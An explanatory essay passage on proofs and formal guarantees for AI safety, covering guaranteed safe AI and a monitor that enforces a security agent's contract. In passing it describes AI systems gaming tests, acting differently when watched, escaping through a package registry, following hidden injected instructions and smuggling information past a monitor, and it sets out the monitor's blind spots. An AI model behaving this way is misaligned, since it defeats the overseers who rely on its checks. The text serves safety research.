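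Kang and Kim's contrast between mathematics and security is less sharp than it seems, because many theorems, like security claims, are Π₁ claims. Checking a million values of n doesn't prove that n(n + 1) is always even, just as a million tests don't prove that a program is secure, but a proof can settle either claim. Kang and Kim accept that searching for a safety proof is like any other search for a proof. The practical difference is that people often rely on software that hasn't been proved safe.

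Kang and Kim's argument from undecidability is also limited. It shows that no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones, but a developer has to prove only one program safe and can design it to make the proof easier. They also concede that the result does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so someone could in principle check them all. But even a small computer has far too many states to check in practice, so people still need a proof that doesn't go through them one by one.

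They also define assurance as all or nothing, which leaves out the partial assurance that tests can give. If a program passes 3,000 tests chosen at random from the inputs it will meet in use, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 of those inputs. This may be enough for a photo editor, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who looks for the inputs that fail.

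### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying proofs and quantified bounds to the effects of AI systems on the world. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety, and err on the side of caution where it is imprecise.
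- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would decide on the acceptable risks through collective deliberation.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. It produces a certificate that others can audit.

For a self-driving car, the world model might describe roads, weather, other vehicles and how people behave. The specification could be a ranked set of rules. The verifier might prove that the car never breaks a certain rule, or establish an upper limit on the probability that it does.

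Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The options for the world model range from having none, through opaque simulators learned from data, to models derived from the laws of physics. The top level needs no world model because its specifications hold in every possible world. Safety specifications range from human judges' intuitions to a complete account of everything people might want. Verification ranges from informal testing to proofs short enough for people to read.

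They argue against relying on tests alone because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

There has been clear progress on the verifier since 2024. The proposal included a plan to train AI systems to translate mathematics into formal statements and prove them, and the provers described earlier now do much of this. It also listed verified versions of existing software as an application, of which the lean-zip project is a partial example. Neither development required a model of the world outside the computer, and the main objections concern such a model.

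### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

A guarantee about a household robot or a medical adviser depends on how people will act and how their bodies will respond, among other things. Small errors in a model of such complex systems can grow quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would amount to a generally intelligent AI system.

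They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This makes the assumption explicit, but the requirement is demanding. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee is about 99 per cent for 10 steps and only 37 per cent for 1,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, presumably from observations of the world.

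The model could instead allow people a wide range of behavior, and the proof would have to cover all of it. A driver might brake, turn or do nothing, and the car would have to remain safe in each case. This avoids having to predict the driver, but the wider the range, the harder the guarantee is to prove. If the model allows people to use advice in any way they like, almost no useful advice can be proved harmless.

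Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system powerful enough to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate understanding of the world. This is the weakest of their replies, since a safety proof has to cover every route, not just the one a dangerous plan would follow. The system's understanding might also be in a form that people can't inspect.

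Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because critics can challenge an explicit assumption, though it may still be false.

### Can anyone define harm?

A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to specify formally, because whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could choose something easier to measure, such as the number of injuries reported, but a capable system might reduce the reports without reducing the injuries. The developer could also have a system learn a definition of harm from human judgements, but even unlimited data can be consistent with several accounts of what people value, and the learned definition may be impossible to interpret.

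Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and suggest starting with narrower specifications, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser provably can't make certain pathogens or that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials. For broader tasks, they suggest combining several specifications, or choosing conditions strict enough to guarantee safety even if they exclude some harmless behaviour. AI systems could help by criticising a proposed specification or finding cases where two versions disagree.

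Narrow specifications are the most convincing answer, but each excludes only the harm it describes. A proof that a synthesiser can't make any pathogen on a list gives no assurance about new pathogens. Some broader specifications would use a neural network to define concepts such as "harm". A proof would then establish that the network classifies the outcomes as harmless, and people would have to test whether its classifications are right.

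Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need a formal account of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. Human review is a partial exception, because a reviewer can reject an output for a reason that nobody wrote down beforehand. But reviewers can overlook problems, and their judgement provides no guarantee.

### Where the proof stops and deployment begins

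A proof about a program or a world model applies to a deployed system only if the system behaves as the model describes. For example, the proof for the program with the request counter counts each call to `send_request` as one request. If the network software repeats failed requests, the program could send more than 10,000 requests even though the proof is correct.

Kang and Kim call the link between the symbols in a proof and events in the world a schema, and argue that a proof can't establish whether the schema is right. In July, OpenAI's tests treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but agents could also make it send other requests. A proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. A theorem about the zeta function does not have this problem, because the zeta function is not a system operating in the world.

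Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply that engineers can build up from simple hardware that reveals tampering and whose physical behaviour they have modelled. This addresses a real weakness, since attackers have defeated formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. Proponents also reply that a deployed system can check its assumptions while it runs and switch to a simpler backup if an assumption fails. But the system can check only what its sensors measure, and the backup must be able to act in time. A backup can often slow or stop a self-driving car, but it can't undo the leak of a secret.

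*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) uses a small example to show the boundary precisely. A company hires an agent to look for security flaws in a client's websites. A contract limits the agent to the client's addresses, two types of read-only request, and 10,000 requests in total, and allows it to report only to the operator. A separate program, the monitor, checks each proposed action against the contract and the actions so far, and blocks any that would break the contract. If a web page contains hidden instructions to send the findings elsewhere, the monitor blocks the attempt, whatever led the agent to make it.

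They prove that every sequence of actions the monitor allows satisfies the contract, even if the agent is hostile, and Lean checks the core of the argument. The theorem is not surprising, because the monitor allows an action only if the contract permits it. Its value lies mainly in making the remaining assumptions explicit:

| Claim | How people can establish it |
|---|---|
| Every sequence of actions that the modelled monitor allows satisfies the contract | A proof checked in Lean |
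| The real monitor works as modelled, and nobody has tampered with it | An assumption about the software and the machine |
| The monitor sees every relevant action before it happens | An assumption about the deployment |
| The monitor's record of each action is accurate | An assumption about the deployment |
| The contract expresses what the client agreed to | Human judgement |
| The content of a permitted request is harmless | Additional checks, with no formal guarantee |

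David and colleagues require the monitor to see every relevant action, and call this the Effect Observability Assumption. It can fail in ordinary use, because a monitor inside the operating system may see that the agent has opened an encrypted connection, but not which type of request the agent sends through it. The monitor therefore has to inspect the request before encryption, and engineers have to make sure the agent has no other way to connect. The theorem also doesn't cover information hidden in the timing or content of permitted requests.

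Even the client's addresses need interpretation. An address that appears to belong to the client may lead to another company's server, and someone has to decide whether the agent may test it. A wrong decision is another case of misformalization, but here it could lead the agent to attack a system whose owner never agreed to a test.

If the assumptions hold, the contract gives a strong guarantee without anyone having to understand the agent or define harm in general. But like the safety policies in proof-carrying code, it sets limits and does not describe the work itself, so an agent that sends 10,000 pointless requests satisfies it. The client can judge how well the agent tested the websites only by less certain means, such as planting known flaws to see if the agent finds them or asking an expert to review its report.
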